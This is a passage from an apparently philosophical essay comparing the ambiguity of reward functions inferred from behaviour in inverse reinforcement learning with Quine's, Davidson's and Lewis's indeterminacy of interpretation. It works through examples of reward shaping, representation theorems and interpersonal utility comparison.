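Shehab and colleagues use a version for tasks of fixed length that also covers tasks without discounting, so it applies to the hallway. An observer can choose any value for each state at each time, and exactly one reward function then produces both the agent's policy and those values. For example, suppose she values the hallway at about 1.31 and the dark room at 0. She then gets the button reward if she values the lit room at 0, and the room reward if she values it at 1.

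The logarithm of the policy is a reward function that always fits. Nora presses left with probability 0.73 and right with probability 0.27, so the function assigns about −0.31 to the left button and −1.31 to the right. The function only records her habits, but van der Laan and colleagues prove that it can be used to answer many practical questions correctly. The difference in value between any two policies is the same under this function as under the agent's true reward, provided that the transitions and the discount factor don't change. This is good evidence for the scale view, because an observer can compare policies without knowing which rival reward function is true.

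Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper described the reward functions that fit an optimal agent, a much larger set than shaping produces. A perfectly rational Nora always presses left, whether it is better by 1 or by 1,000, so her choices don't show which. If she is noisy, her mistakes show how much better left is, because she makes fewer when more is at stake.

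Kang credits the theorem to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, and to Cao and colleagues, who gave the version for softly optimal agents in 2021. Skalse and colleagues then worked out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between paths. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extended such results to general state and action spaces, which can be infinite.

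### Swapping the wires

Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, so that the left button leads to the dark room and the right button to the lit one. Nora should still press left under the button reward, but she should press right under the room reward. A robot that opened doors for her would take her to a different room depending on which reward function it had learned.

This is puzzling, because one reward function is a shaped version of the other and shaping is supposed to be harmless. The explanation is that the shaping took 1 away from the left button because that button led to the lit room. In the room reward, the deduction remains part of the left button's reward even after the button stops leading there. If we write the shaping term over the room that Nora actually reaches, the deduction moves to the right button when the wires change. The table shows the reward for pressing the button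 plus the reward in the room:

| Wiring and path | Button reward | Room reward | Button reward, with shaping for the room reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: left to lit room | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Old: right to dark room | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| New: left to dark room | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| New: right to lit room | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

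The last column agrees with the button reward in every row, so the disagreement disappears.

Turning the button reward into the room reward therefore takes two changes. The first is true shaping, which is harmless with either wiring. The second changes the rewards for two events that were impossible with the old wiring, namely reaching the dark room by pressing left and reaching the lit room by pressing right. Skalse and colleagues find that the behavior of noisy agents doesn't rule out either kind of change. Besides shaping, one can redistribute an action's reward among the states it might lead to, as long as the expected reward stays the same, so the rewards for impossible events can take any value.

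The difference doesn't show in the theorem's formula because its rewards depend only on the state and the action. The formula averages over the next state, which makes the reward function depend on the present wiring.

A change in the discount factor can cause similar trouble. Suppose we shape the button reward by giving the dark room a potential of 3. Nora then gets 3 for pressing right and loses 3 when she leaves the dark room. With no discounting, this adds up to 0, so she still prefers the left button, which earns 1. But if the later loss counts only half as much to her, pressing right is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and she will prefer it. The shaping has to use Nora's own discount factor to be harmless.

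### Why proxy functions are different

Celsius and Fahrenheit can both express any object's temperature in any circumstance, so heating something won't show which scale is correct. Proxy functions likewise preserve the truth values of sentences when the facts change. If Italy gave up Rome, "Rome is a city in Italy" would become false under both the ordinary scheme and the one that shifts every term's reference 100 miles south.

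*Davidson on reference* (Williams 2012) gives an example in which "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, Beth, and "runs" is true of anyone who is the best friend of someone who runs. If everyone has exactly one best friend and no two people share one, "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs.

In a modified version of the example, "Asa" always refers to Beth, while "runs" still depends on who is friends with whom. If Beth later becomes Carl's best friend instead of Asa's, "Asa runs" will be true when Carl runs, because "runs" adjusts to the new friendships while "Asa" still refers to Beth. The room reward fails in the same way, because the bonus for being in the lit room moves with the light while the deduction stays with the left button.

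So the button reward and the room reward are real rivals, even by Davidson's standard. As Gross describes that standard, two theories capture the facts equally well if *all* the evidence confirms them equally. That evidence includes what Nora would do after the wires changed, and the two reward functions predict different behavior in that case. Her behavior in the original hallway underdetermines her reward, but there is still a fact about which reward function fits her better.

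### Using different environments to narrow the rewards

An observer who can watch Nora with both wirings can work out what she likes. Let $x$ be how much more she likes pressing left than pressing right, and let $y$ be how much more she likes the lit room than the dark one. Her choices reveal that she prefers left by $x + y$ with the old wiring and by $x - y$ with the new.

If she presses left 73 percent of the time with both wirings, both amounts are 1, so $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, and she cares only about the button. If she presses left 73 percent of the time with the old wiring and 27 percent with the new, then $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and she cares only about the light. If she instead presses left 50 percent of the time with the new wiring, she cares about both equally. This assumes that she knows about the new wiring. Otherwise, the observer would mistake her ignorance for a liking for the left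 button.

Amin and Singh proposed that observers choose the environments in which they watch an agent, so as to narrow down its reward function. They showed that if an observer can set the transitions however she likes, a small number of experiments will reveal the reward function as fully as behavior can. The experiments can't remove representational ambiguity, because some different reward functions produce the same behavior in every environment.

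Variety also matters when an agent responds to someone else. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider games in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds, as poachers respond to ranger patrols. Suppose rangers guard a reserve on half of all days, chosen at random. One poacher values going there at 4 on unguarded days and 0 on guarded days. Another values it at 2 on any day. Both expect an average of 2, so they behave alike. But if the rangers start guarding the reserve every day, the first poacher has no reason to go, while the second has as much reason as before.

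Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no single patrol policy lets the rangers be confident of finding a nearly optimal policy, however many of the poacher's responses they observe. Their method varies the patrols to get more informative responses. The loss from using an imperfect estimate of the poacher's rewards then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations cut it by about half.

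Researchers who can't vary the environment often choose one reward function by convention. Kang describes two such conventions. Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. In a well-known study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine, and the model specified its cost. Some machine learning researchers assume instead that rewards depend only on the state an agent is in.

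In the hallway, if we set the rewards for pressing right and for leaving either room to 0, we get the button reward. If rewards can depend only on where Nora is, we get the room reward, or one that penalizes the dark room instead. Kang calls the economists' convention a normalization, which is reasonable while the wiring stays the same. But unlike the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of convention changes what a robot would do after the swap. With one convention it would press left for Nora, and with the other it would press right.

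### Where the scale comparison holds

The comparison holds for positive rescaling if we adjust the noise to match, and for potential shaping over the states an agent reaches if the discount factor stays the same. It also holds for adding a constant when the agent's choices don't affect how long the task lasts. Within these limits, no choice in any environment depends on which version an observer uses, so the observer gains nothing by asking which version is really Nora's.

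The view does not hold for reward functions that agree only because of how the present environment works. How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is for. Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data would give the same result. Either reward function will do for predicting what Nora does in the original hallway, but the choice between them matters for a robot that has to work in other buildings.

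The comparison also fails if we stop assuming that Nora is rational. On one account she likes cake best, and on another fruit would be better for her but the cake is too tempting. With suitable planners, both accounts can fit everything she would do in any environment, so we can't tell them apart by changing the wiring or the menu. In Davidson's emerald case, a change in what "blue" means similarly makes up for a change in what the speaker believes. By his standard, the two accounts of Nora capture the facts equally well.

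But a temperature reading is useful only with its scale, while a robot that serves Nora's dinner uses the reward function without the planner. It will serve cake on one account and fruit on the other. One could argue that the sign-reversed reward only needs its signs changed back. But no such conversion turns "cake is better for her" into "fruit is better for her". Lepore and Ludwig's objection applies here, because anyone who understands the two sentences knows that they are not equivalent.

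## The view that preferences are determinate but not fully shown in choice

Nora might eat cake every evening because she loves it or because she can't resist it. A realist about preferences holds that these are different conditions, and that there is a fact about what Nora wants whether or not her behavior reveals it. The realist can accept that both accounts fit everything she would ever do. Like Chomsky on rival translations, the realist concludes only that the evidence is not enough to decide between them.

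### Loving cake and being unable to resist it

Suppose the bakery closes for good and Nora eats fruit from then on. With suitable planners, a Nora who loved the cake and a Nora who couldn't resist it would still behave alike, down to what they told their friends about the bakery. But the realist says that the first is now worse off, because she has lost a pleasure, and the second is better off, because she is rid of a nuisance.

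We rely on this difference whenever we explain weakness of will. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, give the example of a dieter who eats a treat. We say he acted against his own interest because he gave in to a passing temptation, and we think he can be criticized for it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey tried to describe such cases without denying that people do what they most prefer. On his account, the dieter prefers having the treat and also prefers not to have that preference. Meacham and Weisberg object that, on this account, any impulse strong enough to move the dieter counts as part of what he values, and that he does nothing wrong by eating the treat, since he can't change his preferences at will.

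If a preference is not just a pattern of choice, the realist has to say what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgment that explains a person's choices. Others still defend "revealed preference theory", which identifies preference with choice, at least in empirical economics. On that theory, Nora's preference for cake consists only in her choices.

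De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, also treats values as psychological facts. He holds that what a person values depends on how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had a chance to show it. This case is easy for the realist because de Font-Reaulx would run away if a scorpion appeared, so his full policy reveals the value. Nora's case is harder because her choices would fit both accounts of her in every situation.

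### Why preferences are closer to behavior than meanings are

A realist can also argue that wants are easier to infer from behavior than meanings are. The word "gavagai" refers to rabbits only by convention, and the same people could have used it for rain, whereas thirst leads people to drink without any convention. Choosing something is the normal expression of preferring it, so an observer who watches enough choices should at least learn how a person ranks her options.

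The American philosopher David Lewis made this idea part of a larger theory. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. These facts include Karl's *raw behavior*, such as the path his fingers take, but not that he is signing a check, because that description already attributes intentions to him. Lewis proposed that the interpreter first infer Karl's beliefs and desires from his raw behavior and the evidence he has encountered in his life, treating his speech as more behavior to explain. The interpreter would then use those beliefs and desires to work out what Karl's sentences mean.

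Davidson's method begins with the sentences a speaker holds true, and Lewis suspected that this part of the problem, taken alone, was severely indeterminate. If Lewis had the order right, Karl's wants could be determinate even if some of his meanings are not.

But a choice shows only how someone ranks the options as she understands them. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper named Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna. An observer can tell that he prefers this can to the next one, but not which food he wants. To find that out, the observer has to separate Ben's desire from his belief, and the best tool for that comes from decision theory.

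### From a ranking to beliefs and desires

A *representation theorem* derives a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences among many options. If her preferences meet certain conditions, they can be represented by a probability function, which gives her degrees of belief, and a utility function, which gives the strength of her desires. She then prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility, the average of its possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, is higher. One typical condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

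A simple bet shows how a ranking can reveal a belief. Suppose Nora must choose between a free dinner if it rains tomorrow and the same dinner if it stays dry. If she takes the first offer, she thinks rain is more likely, provided the dinner would be worth as much to her in either weather. Once an observer knows some of her probabilities, he can measure her desires by offering her gambles with different prizes.

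Lewis and Davidson both relied on a theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966 for Jeffrey's version of decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions according to how much they would welcome the news that each is true. Acts are propositions too, so choosing an act amounts to making one of them true. The main condition on the ranking is that it averages. As Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honor, explained it, if A and B can't both be true and you prefer A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them. If $P$ is probability and $V$ is utility, the rule for such propositions is

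$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Meacham and Weisberg warn against reading too much into any such theorem. We can represent a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but it is not one. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but took on the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. The theorem would assign Holmes the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they would no longer match his beliefs and desires. The theorem also can't represent anyone as giving in to temptation, because if Nora always chooses cake, it gives cake the higher utility.

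Lewis and Davidson have an answer to the first worry. They held that the principles of rational choice partly define belief and desire, so there is no separate state of mind that a good representation could leave out. But even if we grant this and set temptation aside by supposing that Nora is ideally rational, her complete ranking doesn't determine what she believes and wants.

### Two accounts of the same ranking

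Nora has eaten cake tonight, so tomorrow she will feel either well or sluggish. On one account, she thinks each is equally likely and gives them utilities of 1 and −1. On the other, she is fairly confident that she will feel well, but she minds feeling sluggish much more than she enjoys feeling well:

| Account and outcome | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First account, well | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
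| First account, sluggish | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Second account, well | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| Second account, sluggish | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

On both accounts, the products add up to 0, which is the utility of learning only that she will feel one way or the other. On both, she would also most like to learn that she will feel well, and would rather learn nothing than learn that she will feel sluggish. The second Nora dislikes feeling sluggish more, which exactly makes up for her thinking it less likely.

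Two outcomes are too few to prove much, because a ranking of three items would fit almost any probabilities. Jeffrey's full theory requires that every proposition can be divided further, without end. "Nora feels well" divides into "she feels well and it rains" and "she feels well and it stays dry", and each of these divides again. Her preferences among all these propositions rule out most rival accounts, but not all of them. Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, gives the rule for those that remain. Apart from the choice of unit for utility, it is

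$$P'(X) = P(X)\,(1 + kV(X)), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{V(X)}{1 + kV(X)}.$$

The example uses $k = ½$, but the rule works for every proposition, however finely we divide them. The new probability of $X$ is its old probability plus $k$ times the product of its old probability and utility. When we join two incompatible propositions, their old probabilities and their products both add, so their new probabilities add too. The product of probability and utility doesn't change, so the averaging rule still holds. The new utility, $V/(1+kV)$, increases with $V$, so the order of preference stays the same.

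The number $k$ is limited because no probability can be negative. If Nora's utilities lie between −1 and 1, $k$ must too. If her utilities had no upper or lower limit, $k$ could only be 0, and the theorem would give a single answer. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions unbounded utility as one of the extra conditions that make the probabilities unique. But it is doubtful that people have unlimited desires, and even more doubtful that nobody could have beliefs without them.

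In *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex*, Abram Demski presents the result geometrically. Each proposition becomes an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose height is its probability times its utility. Joining two incompatible propositions with "or" adds their arrows. Demski thinks that only the system of preferences matters and that the choice of axes is arbitrary. On that reading, the two accounts of Nora differ only in their choice of axes.

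A realist will disagree, because the accounts can differ about which of two things an agent thinks more likely. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, illustrate this with an agent named Karla and two propositions. One is that it will snow in London and Karla will have a successful career. The other replaces London with Copenhagen.

Suppose Karla gives the London proposition a probability of 0.20 and a utility of 1, and the Copenhagen one a probability of 0.22 and a utility of 0.5. With $k = ½$, the probabilities become 0.30 and 0.275. The London proposition is now the more probable one, although her preferences haven't changed. But which city she thinks is more likely to get snow seems to be an ordinary fact about her, and a change of scale shouldn't alter it.

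Such a reversal is impossible for two propositions that Karla would welcome equally. If she doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions have the same utility, so the rule multiplies both probabilities by the same number and their order stays the same. Her preferences therefore settle which of the two she thinks more likely, and the doubt concerns only propositions that she would welcome to different degrees. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go too far when they write that a reversal is possible for any two independent propositions that she considers neither almost certainly false nor nearly neutral.

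For Davidson, ambiguity about beliefs leads to ambiguity about language. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true if she gives it a probability above about 0.5. If one account of her beliefs assigns two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another assigns them 0.4 and 0.6, the accounts differ on which sentence she holds true. Davidson's interpreter tries to translate her sentences so that as many as possible of those she holds true are in fact true. The two accounts therefore lead him to different translations.

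### Savage, Joyce and Bradley

Decision theorists know several ways to get a single probability function. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of them helps an interpreter who starts with only the physical facts about a person. With existing theorems, the interpreter faces a trilemma: a theorem may allow several conflicting accounts (*underdetermination*), set conditions that no one's preferences meet (*inapplicability*), or require information that he can't get from the physical facts (*inaccessibility*). Jeffrey's theory has the problem of underdetermination.

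Leonard Savage's 1954 theory gives a unique answer by using many more preferences. It starts with a set of states of the world and a set of consequences, and treats every way of assigning consequences to states as an act that a person can rank. Some of these are "constant acts", which have the same consequence whatever happens. For example, the theory requires an act with the same consequence whether a meteorite kills everyone next year or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform such an act, or sensibly believe that she could. A later version needs only two constant acts, but even two are hard to find if the states include the end of humanity.

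Savage's theory also has the problem of inaccessibility. The theorist chooses the states and consequences, but the agent may divide up the world differently. To apply the theory, the interpreter must find states that Karla regards as independent of what she does, so he must already know some of her beliefs.

James Joyce kept Jeffrey's theory and added a second ranking, of how confident a person is in each proposition compared with the others. The two rankings together determine a single probability function. But the second ranking doesn't follow from the person's preferences or from anything else in the theory, and Joyce never meant it to, since he rejected attempts to reduce belief to preference. An interpreter who could see which of two things Karla thinks more likely would already have what he wanted to get from the theorem.

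Richard Bradley's solution was to add preferences among "if" sentences. For example, you might rather learn "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" than "if there is beef, there will be beer". Bradley proved that enough preferences of this kind remove the ambiguity. An interpreter can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but he can't offer her a choice that reveals how she ranks the two "if" sentences. He could ask her, but he would first have to know which of her words means "if".

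Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call the prospects for a better theorem bleak, though they don't claim that one is impossible. A theorem that applies to ordinary people has to place only weak conditions on their preferences, and weak conditions determine only the products of probability and utility.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson use the trilemma to argue against the claim that the physical facts and the principles of interpretation are together enough to determine what Karla believes and wants. They are not arguing against realism, since they assume that there is a fact about what she believes and wants, and they count it as a failure when an interpreter can't identify it.

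### Lewis's missing constraints

Lewis had expected this kind of problem and decided how he would respond. He allowed two sorts of indeterminacy. Quine's examples had convinced him that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of single words. He also accepted that if no account of a person fits all the principles perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, and suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he would not accept that two accounts could both fit perfectly and still conflict. A proof that the known constraints allowed this, he wrote, would show "that we have not yet found all the constraints."

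Lewis called this position a credo. No proof of indeterminacy could count against it, because he would treat any such proof as a reason to look for another constraint. This is still a reasonable policy if there are plausible constraints left to find.

Elliott (2023) argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the 1974 paper has misled readers about the facts Lewis could draw on. One of several myths Elliott identifies is that Lewis's theory relies on representation theorems. In later work, Lewis required an account of Karl to fit both what Karl does now and what he would do if he had met with different evidence. For example, Karl may count as afraid of clowns because he would run from a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never encounters a clown. Karl's present state has to make sense as part of a network of states that different experiences would have led to, and each state constrains how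 we may interpret the others.

This is a strong demand, but by itself it doesn't help us choose between the two accounts of Nora. Once she learns something new, her choices depend on the utilities of more specific propositions, such as "I eat fruit and it is raining". The rule that turns one account into the other also preserves the order of those utilities, so both accounts predict the same choices after any evidence.

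To choose between them, we need Lewis's other kind of constraint, on what it is reasonable to believe and want. Elliott says this constraint serves mainly to select among accounts that fit equally well. Nora has eaten cake on hundreds of evenings and felt sluggish after about half of them, so 0.5 is a reasonable degree of belief and 0.75 is not. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that an interpreter can't use her history this way until he knows what she believed beforehand and how she interprets her evidence. Elliott says Lewis's interpreter doesn't have to establish these things first, but can solve for all her attitudes together and keep the solution that makes the best sense of her as a whole.

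An example of Demski's suggests another constraint. A traveler has to go left or right and doesn't know which of two countries she is in. In the first country, the left path leads to a wealthy and charitable city and the right path to bandits. In the second, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. The last two columns apply the rule with $k = ½$:

| Country and path | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
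|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| First country, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Second country, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Second country, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

Going left is the better choice on both accounts. On the first, her choice of path is not evidence about where she is. On the second it is, because the first country has a probability of 2/3 if she goes left and only 2/7 if she goes right. (Demski uses a different redescription, in which the false evidence points the other way.) If we require that sensible people don't treat their choices as evidence about unrelated facts, only the first account is acceptable. Demski agrees that the correlation is weird, but considers it cheating to adopt axioms that exclude it.

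So Lewis's confidence about trade-offs between belief and desire seems justified. Fairly modest principles about reasonable belief rule out many of the strange accounts. An interpreter has to assume these principles, since none of Nora's choices confirms them.

The same confidence is less convincing when Nora may either love cake or be unable to resist it. She resembles the compulsive thief, whose desires Lewis was willing to leave partly indeterminate. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later admitted that he had posed the problem too individualistically, by considering only the facts about Karl. If facts about other people also count, an interpreter might ask what a state like Nora's usually does in those people. If it usually goes with regret and broken resolutions, that would be a reason to call it a weakness in her too.

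### Inferring beliefs and wants together

Researchers who infer rewards from behavior face the same trade between belief and desire. Rawat and Rust explain that behavior alone can't identify both an agent's rewards and its beliefs. If we also have to infer what Nora expects, we add four unknowns to her four rewards: how likely she thinks she is to feel sluggish after each food in each state.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. If cake leaves Nora sluggish half the time, the economist assumes that she knows it. Like Lewis's requirement of reasonable belief, this assumption limits which beliefs can be attributed to her, but it is much stricter. It leads economists to wrong conclusions about the preferences of anyone who is misinformed.

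Researchers can also assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. This was possible because the researchers could assume that a player gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The method would give wrong results for a player who had taken a bribe to lose, but the assumption is hard to doubt for most professional matches. Few choices people make at home have such an obvious goal.

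Other methods let both vary and look for the most probable combination. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans and colleagues (2015) built models that infer preferences, beliefs and biases from the same choices. Human volunteers who were shown the choices also explained them partly as departures from the best course of action. De Font-Reaulx recommends a similar approach for Ben. If an observer already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, the most likely explanation is that he picked up the wrong can.

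De Font-Reaulx's main proposal is to infer values from other values. For example, a woman named Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu. A program that infers only rewards might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. Someone who knows her reason can predict what she would think of other ways to avoid the flu. A utility function leaves out her reason, because it records only how much she values each thing.

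But even at this level, different combinations of belief and desire can produce the same preference. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu 10 points below not having it and thinks the shot cuts her risk from 20 percent to 5. The shot is worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 points to her. If she rates the flu 50 points below and thinks the shot cuts her risk only from 20 percent to 17, it is worth 50 × 0.03, which is also 1.5. Knowing why she wants the shot doesn't tell us how much she fears the flu unless we also know what she believes about the vaccine.

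This research is somewhat encouraging for realists, because it treats beliefs and wants as separate things to discover and often recovers plausible ones. But every method gets its answer by fixing something in advance, such as accurate beliefs, a known goal, or a probability for each combination of beliefs and wants, so a plausible result doesn't show that the answer was already there to be found.

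### What realism costs

A realist can accept every theorem about the ambiguity of rewards, including Armstrong and Mindermann's, and Bolker's theorem as well. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* studies agents such as people who plan to eat fruit tomorrow but choose cake when tomorrow comes. Here too, an observer can only partially identify the agent's reward function.

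None of these results depends on the assumption that there is nothing more to wanting something than the evidence for it. Quine's argument depends on two further premises, that only behavior counts and that any question the physical facts leave open has no answer. A realist has to reject at least one of them.

The realist gives up less by rejecting the first. Two Noras who behave alike in every situation may still have different brains, and that difference might make one love cake and the other eat it against her own preferences. The realist can then agree with Quine that every real difference comes with a physical difference.

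If their brains don't differ in any relevant way, he has to reject the second step. Two people could then be physically identical and still want different things, which physicalism rules out. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude only that decision theory doesn't provide the argument for physicalism that Lewis and Davidson hoped for, not that physicalism is false. They also mention philosophers who think that what a person believes and wants depends partly on what her experience is like. A realist of that kind could say that enjoying cake feels different from craving it, but this still conflicts with physicalism if two physically identical people could have different feelings.

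Lewis assumed that two physically identical Karls can't differ in what they believe or desire, and that indeterminacy begins wherever the physical facts stop settling the matter. His realism therefore depends on finding enough constraints. If he had become convinced there were no more to find, he would have had to agree with Quine about whatever remained unsettled.

A realist who accepts that two physically identical Noras could want different things has a further difficulty. He began with the idea that a preference is a judgment that explains what a person chooses. But the same nerves fire in both Noras and both reach for the same plate, so the difference between what they want explains no difference in what they do.

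## The view that shared assumptions settle what evidence leaves open

A translator who accepts Quine's thesis still has to write something next to "gavagai" in her dictionary. Quine expected her to write "rabbit", because that is the simplest entry and lets her talk easily with the speakers. In practice, as List notes, long-standing conventions settle the choice. Two English speakers rely on a similar convention when each takes the other's "rabbit" to mean rabbit.

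Indeterminacy therefore doesn't make translation impossible. People may have good reasons to adopt a particular manual, and that manual then gives a definite answer to whether two words mean the same. The same could be true of wants. Even if nothing Nora does can show whether she likes cake or can't resist it, there may be good reasons to adopt one account of her and act on it.

### One can of soup

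List developed this idea to address whether we can compare one person's utility with another's. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example from Richard Jeffrey. Two children, Adam and Eve, have to agree on one can of soup for lunch. Adam loves clam chowder and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. They agree on chowder because both believe Adam's preference is stronger.

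Economists have traditionally denied that any evidence could support this belief. The English economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as sensitive as another. If all its pleasures and pains were greater in the same proportion, nobody could discover the difference, because people weigh their own motives only against each other. Eve's mild liking for tomato soup might then be stronger than Adam's disgust.

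List compares this problem with translation. An observer attributes both meanings and utilities to other people, can't experience either as they do, and has to rely on outward signs. Unlike meaning, utility is a form of welfare. The economists also assumed that Adam at least knows his own utilities, whereas Quine denied that even a speaker has private access to what he means.

### What choices and faces reveal

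List asks what an observer could work out from unrealistically good evidence. Suppose the observer knows how each child ranks every possible lunch. Any utilities that preserve a child's ranking will then fit the evidence. If Adam prefers chowder to bread and bread to tomato soup, his utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or they could be 100, 2 and 1.

Choices among lotteries narrow this down. If Adam is indifferent between bread and a coin toss that gives him one soup or the other, the value of bread to him is halfway between the values of the two soups. His choices fix the relative sizes of his gains and losses, but not their absolute size. The numbers 1, ½ and 0 fit his choices, and so do 1,000, 500 and 0. The same is true for Eve, so Jevons's problem remains.

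The observer might also use bodily signals, such as facial expressions, heartbeat or the activity of nerve cells. List considers three kinds of signal and supposes that each agrees perfectly with the person's choices:

| Evidence about each person | What it settles within one person | What it adds if the signal means the same in everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings of options | The order of the options | (No signal) |
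| Rankings of lotteries too | The relative sizes of gains and losses | (No signal) |
| Rankings, and a signal that rises with utility | The order of the options | Who is better off |
| Lottery rankings, and a signal that rises with the gain from a switch | The relative sizes of gains and losses | Who gains more, and by how much |
| Rankings, and a signal of pleasure, neutrality or pain | The order, and which options give which signal | Who is above or below a shared zero |

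The last column rests on an assumption that the signals alone can't support. Suppose Adam's grimace at losing the chowder measures 6 on some scale, and Eve's frown at losing the tomato soup measures 2. If both faces show feeling in the same proportion, Adam loses three times as much. But if Eve's face shows feeling at a tenth of the rate Adam's does, her loss is 20 to his 6. An observer can always multiply someone's utilities by ten and assume that the person expresses them at a tenth of the rate. A reward function and a planner can be traded off in the same way.

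Whether we accept the assumption affects how we can combine people's preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can turn people's separate rankings into one collective ranking while meeting four mild conditions. The method must handle any combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to any others, and give no single person the power to decide everything. List explains that some methods do meet all four conditions if we can make any one of the comparisons in the last column.

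### List's two ways of closing the gap

One way to compare the children's preferences is to give certain states normative significance. We could decide that going hungry counts as 0 for every child and a favorite meal counts as 1. The children's choices among lotteries then determine the values of everything else. If Adam is indifferent between chowder and a lottery with a 90 percent chance of his favorite meal and a 10 percent chance of going hungry, chowder is worth 0.9 to him. Suppose tomato soup is worth 0.1 to Adam, while chowder is worth 0.5 to Eve and tomato soup 0.6. If they had tomato soup instead of chowder, Adam would lose 0.8 and Eve would gain only 0.1, so they should have the chowder.

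This method needs no bodily signals, but we stipulated, rather than discovered, that hunger is equally bad for both children, because we think their hunger should count equally. List points out that we do something similar whenever we assume that two people with happy families, many friends and similar jobs are about equally well off.

The other way is to fix a link between a signal and utility, so that the same grimace counts as the same displeasure in everyone. A realist can hold that this link is true, perhaps because utility depends on a physiological state that works alike in all of us. The economist John Harsanyi defended assuming such a link as good scientific method. If two people have similar preferences and react similarly, he argued, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". A skeptic will reply that science gives us no reason to assume that there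 is a difference or that there isn't. List thinks we can adopt the link as a principle of simplicity, much as English speakers assume they all mean the same thing by "rabbit" until something goes wrong.

### Assumptions that people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann call for something similar in inferring rewards. Because behavior alone rules out no reward function, they want researchers to supply *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational or as a plausible want. They think the assumption that people are rational apart from random noise is too strong, because people also make systematic mistakes, and that a general preference for simple accounts is too weak. They hope that a small set of assumptions between these extremes would let an observer infer the rest from enough data.

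They also argue that people must already have such assumptions. We constantly judge that a friend wanted one thing and did another by mistake, and different observers often reach the same judgment. But their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so if Nora's friends agree about her, they must share some assumptions that they didn't learn by watching people behave.

A child may well learn these assumptions from the way adults talk about wanting, just as she learns the conventions of her language. But learning a practice from other people is different from finding evidence in their behavior that the practice is right.

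List's assumptions are not enough for Nora's case, because he assumes that people normally choose what has more utility for them. That is in doubt with Nora, so we also need an assumption about her planner. Even a weak one can help. Suppose the pull of immediate pleasure adds at most 0.2 to an option's score. Since Nora takes the cake, fruit can't be better for her than cake by more than 0.2. We still don't know which is better, but a robot that serves cake loses at most 0.2 a night, whereas without the assumption it could have lost as much as 2. We could also use List's method of fixed states and assume that being ill is worse for everyone than being well. This assumption rules out the sign-reversed version of any account that agrees with it.

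### What a wrong assumption costs

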